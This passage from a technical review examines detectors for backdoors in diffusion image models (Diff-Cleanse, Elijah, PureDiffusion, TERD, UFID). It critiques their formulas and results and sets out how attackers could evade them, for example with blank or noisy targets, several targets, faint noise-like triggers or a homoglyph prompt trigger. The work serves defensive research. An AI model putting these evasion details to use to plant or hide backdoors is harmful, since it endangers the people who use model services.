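The upper limit of 8.5 is also puzzling. With 256 brightness levels, entropy cannot exceed 8 bits, so the limit would never apply. Perhaps Jiang and colleagues count colours instead of grey levels, in which case the entropy of a 1,024-pixel picture can reach 10 bits. If they use grey levels, only the lower limit has any effect. They report that narrowing the band to 1.0–7.5 made little difference, but that doesn't show which they count. The first version of the paper gives the limits as 0.1 and 0.9, so the scale must have changed between versions.

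### Targets outside the band

The entropy term relies on the assumption that attackers want a target that means something to people. That is reasonable for someone who wants to embarrass a company with an offensive picture. But a saboteur may only want an image service to fail on command, and a black picture would be enough for that. Another attacker might want a picture that looks like static to people but carries a message that software can read.

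A plain target can still be detected. The targets in the tests include a grey box, which has an entropy of about 0.3 bits if the box is 8 by 8 pixels and the background is flat. This is inside the original band but outside the narrower one, as any flat shape on a flat background would be. Performance hardly changed with the narrower band, so a target slightly outside the band may still be detectable.

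A blank target is harder to detect. The entropy term pushes the search away from the attacker's real trigger, because that trigger produces the kind of picture the term penalises. The tester could drop the term, but then clean models would cause false alarms again. The same conflict arises for a noisy target if the upper limit works as intended. An attacker could also add grain to an offensive photograph, which raises its entropy while leaving it recognisable.

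Jiang and colleagues list only recognisable pictures and simple shapes as targets, so how well these evasions would work is unknown. Their one adaptive attack instead tries to hide the neurons involved in the backdoor by adding a training penalty that makes the network respond more similarly to ordinary and triggered noise. A strong penalty ruined the training, and Diff-Cleanse detected the backdoor at both weaker settings.

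### How many pictures must be alike?

Diff-Cleanse computes the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio (MSCR) and flags the model if the ratio reaches 0.5. Two pictures count as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.9. The name suggests that the MSCR is the size of the largest group of similar pictures divided by the number of pictures in the batch, so a ratio of 0.5 would mean that half the pictures belong to one group.

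However, the printed formula divides the number of similar pairs by the number of pictures, and the appendix gives no clearer version. In a batch of 100 pictures, the group reading requires 50 similar pictures, while the literal reading requires only 50 similar pairs, and a group of just 11 similar pictures contains 55. If all 100 pictures were alike, there would be 4,950 similar pairs and a "ratio" of 49.5.

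The group reading is almost certainly intended. On the literal reading, about 1% of the pairs in a batch would be enough to raise a flag. A clean CIFAR-10 model draws from only ten classes, so about one pair in ten shows the same class, and some of those pairs could easily pass 0.9. This could cause frequent false alarms, which would be hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. The published code is still worth checking before reusing the threshold.

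The first version of the paper used a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.999, and flagged a model if even one pair of pictures passed it. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that pictures from natural triggers vary slightly, while those from a planted trigger are almost exact copies. A threshold of 0.9 on CLIP embeddings is too loose to detect that difference, so the method has to rely on the entropy term to exclude natural triggers. However, the looser threshold allows the method to match different pictures of the same subject, such as two horses, which would not pass 0.999.

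For class targets, the published algorithm lowers the similarity threshold further, to 0.75. A defender doesn't know in advance whether the target is one image or a class, and anything that passes 0.9 also passes 0.75, so catching both means accepting the false-positive rate at 0.75. This could be a problem for a model that generates only celebrity faces, because its ordinary outputs already have a lot in common. The algorithm also checks the ratio in every round of the search, which gives a clean model many chances to be flagged by mistake.

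### Detection results

Jiang and colleagues ran Diff-Cleanse once on each of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The backdoored models cover the same three attacks as Elijah's evaluation. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, the poisoning rates range from 10% to 90% and the triggers from 8 by 8 to 18 by 18 pixels. In the table, "accuracy" is the share of models that the detector classified correctly, and "trigger success" is the share of pictures made with the reconstructed trigger that match the attacker's target.

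| Attack | Models or target | Elijah: accuracy | Elijah: trigger success | Diff-Cleanse: accuracy | Diff-Cleanse: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 56% | 100% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion | deterministic samplers, faces | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
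| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| VillanDiffusion | LDM, faces | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | one image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | class inside the training data | – | – | 100% | 71% |
| TrojDiff | class outside the training data | – | – | 100% | 73% |

The classes in the last two rows were horses for CIFAR-10, smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths for the face models, and the handwritten digit 7 as the outside class. Diff-Cleanse classified all of these models correctly, although their triggered outputs vary. The 71% trigger success is better than it looks, because even TrojDiff's real trigger produced recognisable horses only about 85% of the time in the original tests. Similar content can therefore reveal at least some backdoors whose target outputs vary, provided the target class is narrow.

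The table gives no separate count of false positives. Accuracy is 100% in eight of the nine rows, so there were few, and the errors in the remaining row could be false alarms or missed backdoors. Even if Diff-Cleanse flagged none of the 177 clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.7% (at 95% confidence), or up to about 170 false alarms on a site with 10,000 clean models. The clean models were also trained on only four standard datasets (digits, CIFAR-10 and two sets of celebrity faces), so the results are weak evidence of how often natural triggers would cause false alarms in generators trained on more varied pictures.

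The testers also had information that a defender would lack. They used the sampler that suits each backdoor, which is DDPM for BadDiffusion models and DDIM for the other two attacks. A defender would have to try both samplers, and each extra run adds another chance of flagging a clean model.

Diff-Cleanse can correctly judge that a model is backdoored without finding the planted backdoor. The first version of the paper describes a TrojDiff model with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as its trigger and Mickey Mouse as its target. Diff-Cleanse found a pattern that put a coloured square in the lower right corner of different pictures, but it never produced Mickey Mouse. Jiang and colleagues call this another backdoor in the model and argue that the repetition would still alert a user. But the attacker had not chosen the coloured square as a target, and a user who saw it in a model of unknown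 origin could not tell whether it came from an attack or from ordinary training.

### The dispute over Elijah

Elijah does far worse here than in its designers' evaluation, where the random forest classified every VillanDiffusion model correctly. Jiang and colleagues used the same detector with the original settings and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 models with deterministic samplers and 50% on LDMs, which is no better than guessing if half the models were clean. They say Elijah's two scores barely differed between clean and backdoored models in these cases.

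A plausible reason is the mismatch between Elijah's λ of 0.5 and VillanDiffusion's doubled correction for deterministic samplers. A search for the wrong strength would tend to find the wrong pattern, which fits the trigger success of 0% to 12% on VillanDiffusion models. The mismatch doesn't explain why the original evaluation went so well with the same setting. The random forest may have been trained on different models in each study, or the wider range of trigger sizes and poisoning rates may have made the task harder. Researchers comparing their own method with a rival also have less reason to get the best results from the rival method.

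Elijah correctly classified all the face models with deterministic samplers, yet its reconstructed triggers never produced the target. The random forest must have picked up some other difference between the clean and backdoored models, and that difference might not exist in models from another source. Jiang and colleagues also argue that a user has little reason to trust a flag without seeing the target. Diff-Cleanse usually does produce the target. It also uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the model, pruning the 1% to 2% of the network's channels that respond most to the trigger and then retraining.

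Later comparisons have not always included Diff-Cleanse. In 2025 Truong and Le named Elijah and TERD, another defence from 2024, as the only defences that reconstruct triggers in diffusion models, and tested their own method against those two.

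## PureDiffusion and TERD: checking the reconstructed trigger as well as the outputs

Elijah and Diff-Cleanse test a model using the pictures it makes with a reconstructed trigger. If Elijah's search finds the wrong pattern, a backdoored model produces ordinary pictures, and their variety is not evidence that the model is clean. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger was a stop sign 18 pixels wide and the target was a pink hat. The attacker's trigger produced the hat in 75% of pictures, but Elijah's reconstructed trigger never did, so no measure of similarity between the pictures made with the reconstruction could have revealed the backdoor.

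A tester can respond by searching more carefully or by examining the reconstructed pattern. PureDiffusion does both, while TERD, another defence from 2024, examines only the pattern.

### Following the trigger over many steps

Elijah looks for the trigger's trace only at step T, where generation begins. PureDiffusion continues the generation to a randomly chosen step t and looks for the trace there, using what Truong and Le call the multi-timestep distribution-shift loss:

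L_MDS = E‖ε_θ(x_t(δ, ε), t) − λ_t δ‖²

Here δ is the candidate trigger, x_t(δ, ε) is the half-finished picture that the model reaches at step t after starting from noise ε plus δ, and λ_t is the share of the trigger that a backdoored network returns at that step. A wrong pattern may leave the right trace at step T by chance, but is less likely to do so at many steps in a row. The search takes more computation than Elijah's because the gradient must pass back through every step from t to T. The first version of PureDiffusion covers the first 10 steps of generation. The extended 2025 version covers 50, and Truong and Le report that a search takes about 40 seconds on one graphics card.

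The tester also needs the values of λ_t, which follow from the noise schedule and the attack. Truong and Le derive a separate formula for each of the three noise attacks, but a defender does not know which attack to expect. Their alternative uses the fact that λ_t does not depend on the trigger. The tester plants a backdoor with a known trigger δ̂ in a copy of the suspicious model, runs the copy, and measures how much of δ̂ comes back:

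λ_t = ε_θ(x_t, t) · δ̂ / ‖δ̂‖²

This still requires a guess about the attack, because the tester has to choose a way to plant the backdoor. Truong and Le propose the procedure for a "gray-box" defender who cannot see the model's weights. But such a defender could hardly retrain a copy or compute the gradients for the search, so in practice the method needs white-box access.

After 30 rounds with L_MDS, the extended version refines the pattern for 500 rounds with a denoising-consistency loss, which does not need λ_t:

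L_DC = E‖[ε_θ(x_t(δ, ε₁), t) − n(ε₁)] − [ε_θ(x_t(δ, ε₂), t) − n(ε₂)]‖²

ε₁ and ε₂ are two draws of noise, and n(ε) is the part of the network's output that the noise accounts for. The remainder comes from the trigger and the target, so with a working trigger and a fixed target it should be the same for both draws. This applies the idea of uniformity inside the network, before there is a finished picture.

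With L_MDS alone, the reconstructed triggers produced the target 93% of the time, and their average distance from the attacker's trigger was 29.8. With L_DC alone, the distance fell to 19.3, but the triggers produced the target only 73% of the time. With both, the success rate was 93% and the distance was 18.3. In nearly half of the extended tests, the reconstructed trigger produced the target more often than the attacker's trigger did.

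### Comparing outputs with and without the trigger

PureDiffusion's output test uses the mean pairwise distance S, as Elijah does, but compares the model with itself. The tester generates K pictures with the reconstructed trigger and K without it, and flags the model if

S(without trigger) ≥ 5 · S(with trigger)

Image size and pixel scale cancel out in this comparison, which removes a problem with Elijah's thresholds. The test also doesn't need clean models for reference.

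The factor of 5 requires a very reliable trigger. Suppose the reconstructed trigger produces the target with probability p and an ordinary picture otherwise. Two pictures match only if both show the target, which has probability p². If all other pairs are about as far apart as ordinary pictures, the trigger lowers S to (1 − p²) of its ordinary value. For S to fall to one fifth, p must be at least √0.8, or about 0.89. A trigger that works four times in five would therefore not be flagged, although a person looking at the pictures would notice the repetition at once.

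Some of the published scores fit this calculation and others don't. In the first version, one backdoor had a warning sign as its trigger and a cat as its target. The attacker's own trigger worked 62.5% of the time and scored 0.28, about what the formula predicts if ordinary pictures score 0.45. But a reconstructed trigger that worked 87.5% of the time scored 0.0006, when the formula gives about 0.1. Either the unsuccessful pictures were near-copies of the target that just missed the criterion for success, or the success rate and the score come from different batches.

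The test is weaker still when a backdoor has several targets. If one trigger leads to three fixed targets equally often, two pictures match only a third of the time, so S falls to about two thirds of its ordinary value even when the trigger never fails. With two targets, S would fall to about half. Because S is an average, the pairs that don't match hide the ones that do. Counting near-identical pairs, as the first version of Diff-Cleanse did, would reveal this backdoor. With 16 pictures and three targets, about 40 of the 120 pairs would be copies, while a clean generator of varied photographs would produce none. The current version of Diff-Cleanse would probably miss the backdoor, since no target would account for half the batch.

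### TERD: judging the pattern

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for not scoring generated images at all. A backdoor's targets can vary, as TrojDiff had already shown, and a reconstructed trigger is sometimes too inaccurate to produce the target but still informative.

The search also doesn't require knowing λ_t. If the tester takes two draws of noise, removes the known noise from each output and subtracts one remainder from the other, the trigger term cancels, whatever its size. TERD minimises the size of this difference, minus a small multiple of ‖r̂‖, where r̂ is the candidate trigger. The subtracted term favours larger patterns, which keeps the search from collapsing to zero. PureDiffusion's later L_DC has the same core.

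Mo and colleagues argue that Elijah's constant of 0.5 is a compromise between the right values for BadDiffusion, which they say approaches 1, and TrojDiff, which they say is 0. The right value for BadDiffusion is in fact about 0.5, but their point about TrojDiff is stronger, because if a TrojDiff network returns only the noise, the trace Elijah looks for is absent. Truong and Le derive a nonzero λ_t for the same attack, so the two groups disagree about what a TrojDiff network returns.

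TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. For the first 3,000 rounds, it uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the unknown target hardly affects the input and random noise can replace it. It then generates a provisional target from the candidate trigger in ten DDIM steps and uses that target to refine the trigger for another 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10 models, the search took 11 to 24 minutes, less than 1% of the model's training time.

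To check a single input x, TERD compares its probability under the reconstructed triggered noise, N(r̂, γ²I), with its probability under N(0, I). It rejects x if the triggered distribution makes it more probable. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion γ is 1, and the rule simplifies to

reject x if r̂ · x > ‖r̂‖²/2

This is the halfway plane from the idealised calculation of how often ordinary noise activates a backdoor. If r is the attacker's trigger, the share of triggered inputs that the rule misses is

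Φ(−(‖r‖² − ‖r̂ − r‖²) / (2‖r̂‖))

The rule therefore catches more than half of triggered inputs whenever the reconstruction error ‖r̂ − r‖ is smaller than the length of the trigger. Suppose the trigger has length 10, and the reconstruction has length 6 and is 8 away from the trigger. Even with this poor reconstruction, the rule misses only 0.13% of triggered inputs and rejects 0.13% of ordinary ones. On a clean model, however, r̂ is close to zero and the two distributions nearly coincide. The rule would then reject almost half of all ordinary inputs, so it is useful only once the tester has reason to think the model is backdoored.

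For that decision, TERD measures how far the two distributions differ at each pixel value i. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For these distributions the standard formula is

d_i = ½ (r̂_i² + γ² − 1 − ln γ²)

TERD then takes the mean M and the variance V of the d_i over all n values:

M = (1/n) Σ d_i  V = (1/n) Σ (d_i − M)²

The values below are for 32-by-32 colour pictures with γ = 1.

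| Reconstructed pattern | Length ‖r̂‖ | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.55 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 1 in a square of 6 by 6 pixels, 0 elsewhere | 10.4 | 0.018 | 0.0085 |
| The same length spread evenly over the picture | 10.4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Random draws from N(0, 1) | about 55 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

M depends only on the length of the pattern, while V is high when the pattern is concentrated in a small area. If the tester has only clean models for comparison, TERD flags a model when M or V is more than three standard deviations above the clean average.

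The method assumes that the search finds almost no trigger in a clean model. Mo and colleagues say this follows from the loss, but it's not obvious that it does. At step T, a clean network that returned its input unchanged would leave the same remainder, r̂, for both draws of noise, so any pattern would satisfy the loss. The assumption must rest on how real networks respond to unfamiliar input. It held in the experiments, where TERD classified every model correctly, with 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack. The TrojDiff models included those with horses and handwritten digits as targets, but the choice of target doesn't affect TERD because it doesn't examine the generated images. TERD also detected all the backdoors with poisoning rates from 2% to 20%, and 2% was the lowest rate at which the attacks worked.

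Mo and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 thresholds on 256-by-256 faces, again without an error. Reusing them may be less safe than this result suggests, because M is inversely proportional to the number of pixels for a trigger of fixed length. The square in the table would have an M of only 0.0003 on a picture of that size. The two 256-by-256 tests used a much larger trigger, a pair of eyeglasses.

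An attacker could try to lower M by making the trigger fainter. When Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's triggers to a tenth of their strength, detection became less reliable, but the model's ordinary pictures also became much worse. This happens because noise containing such a faint trigger overlaps with ordinary noise.

### Using both tests

PureDiffusion adds a KL test modelled on TERD's to its output test, and flags a model if it fails either one. Truong and Le tried to evade each test with a different set of backdoored models. One set had three targets, and the other had triggers limited in size to resemble Gaussian noise. "Caught" below is the share of backdoored models the detector flagged, and "cleared" is the share of clean models it did not flag.

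| Test | Three targets: caught | Three targets: cleared | Noise-like trigger: caught | Noise-like trigger: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 52.46% | 93.22% | 96.52% | 98.20% |
| Trigger only | 97.11% | 98.76% | 23.65% | 92.89% |
| Both | 97.92% | 98.90% | 97.02% | 99.23% |

The output test still detected half of the models with three targets, more than would be expected from the calculation for a shared trigger. Perhaps each target had its own trigger. A search that found one trigger would then produce images of only one target, so the images would again be similar.

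The last row can't be right if the detector worked as described. If either test can flag a model, a clean model has to pass both, so the combination can't clear more clean models than the stricter test alone. With the same models and thresholds, it would clear at most 93.22% in one experiment and 92.89% in the other, a false-positive rate of at least about 7% instead of 1%. The gain in detection is believable, but the table does not show that it comes without more false alarms.

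The experiments also don't cover an attacker's obvious next step, combining three targets with a noise-like trigger. If each test performed as it did alone, the two together would catch between 52% and 76% of such models.

### Hard triggers and low poisoning rates

The main comparison covers 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Truong and Le ran Elijah and TERD with their original settings on two sets of triggers. The first set contained the default triggers of the three attacks, such as a grey box and a small stop sign. The second contained triggers they had chosen as harder to reconstruct, including warning signs and a larger stop sign.

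| Attack | Detector | Default: caught | Default: cleared | Hard: caught | Hard: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 89% | 47% | 25% | 50% |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 96% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 43% | 87% | 16% | 83% |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 93% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
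| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 12% | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 89% | 96% | 6% | 86% |
| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 76% | 96% |

TERD's drop from 96% to 12% on BadDiffusion is the clearest evidence in the table that the trigger search is the weak point. TERD does not check output images, so a faulty similarity measure cannot explain the drop.

The classifier that Elijah trains on the scores must also have transferred badly to VillanDiffusion. With default triggers, Elijah flagged 40% of the clean models but only 12% of the backdoored ones. A failed trigger search makes backdoored models look clean, but it should not make them look cleaner than clean models. Mo and colleagues had similar trouble with the classifier. In their tests, Elijah flagged every TrojDiff model but also every clean model tested alongside them. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that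 it made no errors on TrojDiff models with a single target image.

How hard a trigger is to reconstruct also depends on the target. For one of the warning signs, TERD's reconstruction produced the target 97% of the time when the target was a cat and never when it was a hat. Results also vary between studies. Elijah's reconstruction for the same warning sign and the hat worked 19% of the time in the first version of PureDiffusion and 78% in the extended one. The ranking of the three detectors on hard triggers is probably sound because the gaps are large, but the exact percentages may not be reproducible. It also matters that Truong and Le chose the hard triggers themselves.

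To test low poisoning rates, Truong and Le used the small stop sign and the hat at rates from 10% to 50%. Around 10%, the triggers that Elijah and TERD reconstructed rarely produced the target, while PureDiffusion's still often did. This is compatible with TERD's perfect detection at 2%, because TERD can detect a backdoor without reconstructing a working trigger. It only needs a pattern that is clearly larger than those it finds in clean models, and a pattern can be that large without producing the target.

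### Triggers that the search misses

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a more serious challenge, a backdoor whose trigger is too faint for people to notice in a picture. Elijah detected none of these backdoors at seven poisoning rates from 5% to 90%, although it detected BadDiffusion at all seven. TERD caught every triggered input for six combinations of visible triggers and targets, but it accepted all of UIBDiffusion's triggered noise as ordinary.

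The problem here is the reconstructed trigger, not the uniformity measure. Han and colleagues used fixed targets, and their real trigger produced the target every time, so pictures made with it would have scored as almost identical. When they added Elijah's reconstructed trigger to the noise instead, the model produced ordinary pictures. Elijah's repair relies on the same reconstruction, and it left the backdoor fully working.

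The trigger's small size can hardly be the whole reason the search fails. Han and colleagues think its lack of clear structure also contributes. They report that adding the trigger changes a picture by a distance of only 1.8, compared with 6.2 for earlier triggers. If the shift in the starting noise were also 1.8, even the best possible test would misjudge Φ(−0.9), or 18%, of triggered and ordinary inputs, and the backdoored network could not do better. A backdoor that works every time and leaves ordinary pictures intact must therefore shift the noise by more than 1.8, which would give a better search something to find. Han and colleagues tested only Elijah and TERD, so it is not known whether PureDiffusion's search would find it.

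The three methods also cover only some backdoor attacks. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* implements TERD to filter noise inputs and Elijah to remove backdoors from models that work without prompts. Of the fourteen published attack variants it lists, only four target such models. The other ten target models that take prompts, where searching for a pattern in the starting noise cannot find a trigger word.

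### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can find out why a detector missed it by generating pictures with the real trigger. If those pictures are alike and the ones from the reconstructed trigger are not, the search for the trigger failed. This explains the misses on Han and colleagues' backdoors and probably most of those on hard triggers. If the pictures vary even with the real trigger, the problem is the uniformity measure, as when one trigger leads to several targets. The warning sign that worked only 62.5% of the time is another example, because even a perfect reconstruction would have scored 0.28.

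A better similarity measure, such as a count of near-identical pairs, helps with multiple targets and unreliable triggers. Examining the reconstructed trigger, as TERD does, helps when the output images vary or the reconstruction is too rough to produce the target. Neither helps if the search finds nothing related to the trigger.

A defender who downloads a model does not have the real trigger, so they cannot make this check. When PureDiffusion or TERD finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may have failed, and the scores look the same in both cases.

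## UFID: testing one input by perturbing it

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) checks each request that users send to an image service. It makes several slightly altered copies of the request, generates a picture from each, and rejects the request if the pictures are too similar. It works with black-box access and doesn't need to search for the trigger, whereas Elijah, Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion and TERD all need the model's weights and a trigger search.

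The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. A backdoored classifier might label any picture with a certain sticker in it as a horse. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) superimposes other images on the incoming picture and records the predicted categories. An ordinary picture's category changes from one overlay to the next, but a trigger keeps forcing the same one, so low entropy in the predictions suggests a trigger. *SCALE-UP* (2023) needs only the predicted labels, not the classifier's probabilities. It scales up the picture's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same.

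A generative model doesn't output labels that can be compared, so UFID needs a measure of how similar the generated images are. It also has to handle triggers in the input noise and in prompts.

### The graph density score

For a noise input x, the tester draws four noise images ε₁ to ε₄ from N(0, I) and adds each to x with a weight of 0.01:

x_j = x + 0.01 · ε_j

With the original, this makes five inputs. The tester can't add Gaussian noise to words, so for a prompt they append a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". Most image services draw the starting noise themselves, so the prompt version is more useful in practice.

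The model generates a picture from each input, and an image encoder, by default a version of CLIP, turns the pictures into embeddings e. The graph density score is

DS = Σ_{m<n} cos(e_m, e_n) / (|M| · (|M| − 1))

where |M| is the number of perturbations. The name comes from treating the pictures as points in a network and the similarities as weights on the lines between them. A high score means the pictures are alike. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the service rejects the request. Otherwise the user receives the picture made from the unaltered input.

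The printed formula is wrong because four pictures form six pairs, but the denominator is 12. Guan and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the original picture counts. Their definition of the graph has |M| pictures, while their algorithm generates |M| + 1. The table shows the consequences for |M| = 4. In the last row, one altered copy produced a different picture, with a similarity of 0.6 to the rest.

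| Batch | Plain average over all pairs of five | Printed formula, five pictures | Printed formula, four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Every pair at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All identical but one | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The different scale is a problem because the threshold τ is a plain average of cosines, which can reach 1. A tester who follows the formula literally might therefore set a threshold that no input can exceed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran UFID on backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion in *BlackMirror* and report average similarities of 0.93 and 0.94 for two attacks. Both are above the highest value the printed formula allows, so their program must divide by the number of pairs.

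### The causal argument and the theorem

Guan and colleagues justify the test with a causal graph. In a clean generation, the starting noise causes the picture, so changing the noise should change the picture. In a backdoored generation, the attack causes both the trigger in the input and the target in the output, and this connection overrides the noise's effect on the picture.

If a backdoored input is ε + r, where r is the trigger, then adding 0.01ε_j gives (ε + 0.01ε_j) + r, which is the same trigger on slightly different noise. A backdoor that works on fresh noise will therefore also work on the perturbed input.

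The claim about clean inputs is much less secure. Guan and colleagues support it with a theorem, which assumes that the model's outputs follow normal distributions, with variance σ_c for clean inputs and σ_b for triggered ones. It also assumes that

σ_c ≥ σ_b + ρ²

where ρ² is the variance of the noise after the perturbation. A lemma states that the perturbation divides both output variances by ρ². The difference between them is then

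σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² = (σ_c − σ_b)/ρ² ≥ 1

so clean pictures still vary more than triggered ones. But this is just the assumption divided by ρ². It gives no reason to perturb anything, since the perturbation shrinks a gap of at least ρ² to a gap of at least 1.

The theorem also differs from the test because its variances refer to pictures generated from independent draws of noise, whereas UFID's five inputs share nearly all their noise. The proof sets ρ² to 2, which corresponds to adding noise at full strength, but a weight of 0.01 gives a ρ² of 1.0001. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, whose variance is at most 1, so the assumed gap could not exist even with the smaller ρ².

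The lemma itself fails in a simple case. Suppose the training pictures follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s in each pixel. A DDIM sampler with many small steps then turns starting noise x_T into approximately

x₀ = μ + s · x_T

Doubling the variance of the noise doubles the variance of the pictures, but the lemma implies that it should halve. The theory therefore does not explain why clean pictures should vary, and the reason depends on the sampler.

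### Random and deterministic samplers

The DDPM sampler adds new noise at every step. With the standard thousand-step schedule, √ᾱ_T is about 0.006, so the correlation between a pixel of the starting noise and the same pixel of the finished picture is below 1%. Five runs from the same starting noise would give five different pictures. The small perturbation adds almost nothing to this variety, and the tester could probably leave it out. Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers on DDPM, so the variety they found in clean batches presumably came from the sampler.

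The DDIM sampler adds no noise, so the perturbation is the only source of variety. In the simple case above, it changes each pixel by about 0.01 × s. If s is 0.5, the change is 0.005, which is too small to see because it is less than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level picture.

Real pictures do not follow a normal distribution, but experiments with real models give similar results. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, studied how pictures generated with DDIM respond to changes in the starting noise. They proved that for small changes the response is approximately proportional to the change, provided the distributions are smooth enough. In their experiments on three datasets, the response stayed close to proportional for moderate changes too, and the picture moved gradually away from the original as they enlarged the perturbation.

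Even if the picture changes in proportion to the noise, the change could be large. *Learning Single Index Models with Diffusion Priors* (2025) proves that the change in the picture is at most a constant L times the change in the noise, if the network itself has a similar limit. But *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that such a constant can become enormous over many sampling steps. The mathematics alone does not rule out large changes, so the pictures Song and colleagues generated are the better evidence.

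If clean pictures do change this little, UFID with a weight of 0.01 would score almost every clean noise input near 1 under DDIM and reject it. Guan and colleagues report no test of noise triggers with a deterministic sampler, although VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff both work with such a sampler.

A larger noise weight would probably solve the problem. If the tester adds noise at full strength and divides the result by √2 to restore the usual variance, two altered copies of a clean input have a correlation of only one half. The division also shrinks the trigger to 71% of its length, but under the idealised halfway-plane assumption, a trigger of length 10 would still work in Φ(2.07), or 98%, of the copies. The right weight depends on the sampler, which a black-box tester may not know. The tester could check whether the sampler is deterministic by submitting the same noise twice.

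Prompts are less of a problem because a service normally draws new noise for every picture. The pictures would therefore differ even without the appended phrases, which make them vary more.

### Detection results

For each noise-trigger attack, Guan and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary noise images and the same images with the trigger added. For prompt triggers, they used captions held back from training. The prompt attacks included Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder so that the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks like a Latin "o", activates the backdoor. In one version the encoder replaces the whole prompt with "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes", and in the other it adds "black and white photo". Another prompt attack, Personalization, uses three to five pictures to teach the model to draw a cat toy when the prompt contains a placeholder word for a dog.

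Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and AUC. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. "Other pictures" are CIFAR-10 photographs for noise triggers and Pokémon drawings for prompt triggers.

| Attack and target | Trigger in | Celebrity faces | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, one image | noise | 0.93 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 1.00 |
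| TrojDiff, class inside the training data | noise | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.98 |
| TrojDiff, class outside the training data | noise | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 1.00 |
| BadDiffusion, one image | noise | 0.97 / 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.95 / 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, one image | prompt | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, one scene | prompt | 0.87 / 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.85 / 0.91 |
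| Rickrolling, one style | prompt | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.87 |
| Personalization, one object | prompt | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.77 / 0.81 |

UFID's noise results are strong for a method with no access to the model's weights, though TERD, which has that access, made no errors in the same tests. UFID's results include TrojDiff attacks that make a model generate horses or digits. An ordinary batch from a CIFAR-10 model draws from ten kinds of object, so five horses stand out.

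Prompt triggers are harder to detect, and the AUC falls as the target leaves more of the picture free to vary. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID is limited when triggered pictures are as diverse as clean ones, and for that case they add a second score that measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

The detector remained effective at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. It did equally well on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 by 256 pixels, but enlarging a small image adds no detail, so this is weak evidence of how well it works on detailed images.

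Other researchers have confirmed the result for fixed targets in prompt models. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports UFID's AUC on everyday captions from a large public collection as 0.96 and above 0.99 for two VillanDiffusion triggers, but only 0.73 for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 0.98 for Rickrolling, so the result may depend heavily on the prompts or the chosen target. Both papers promote rival detectors, so the researchers had little reason to tune UFID well.

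Zhai and colleagues also tested Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a different network type. UFID's AUC was 0.48 on the version of the attack that replaces the whole prompt, no better than guessing. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to perturbations. If an appended phrase changes the triggered pictures too, those pictures no longer look unusually alike.

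### A threshold from different inputs

To set τ, Guan and colleagues generate one picture from each of 20 clean inputs. They calculate each picture's average similarity to the other 19 and use the highest average as the threshold. The threshold is therefore based on pictures from different inputs, while a request's score is based on pictures from copies of one input.

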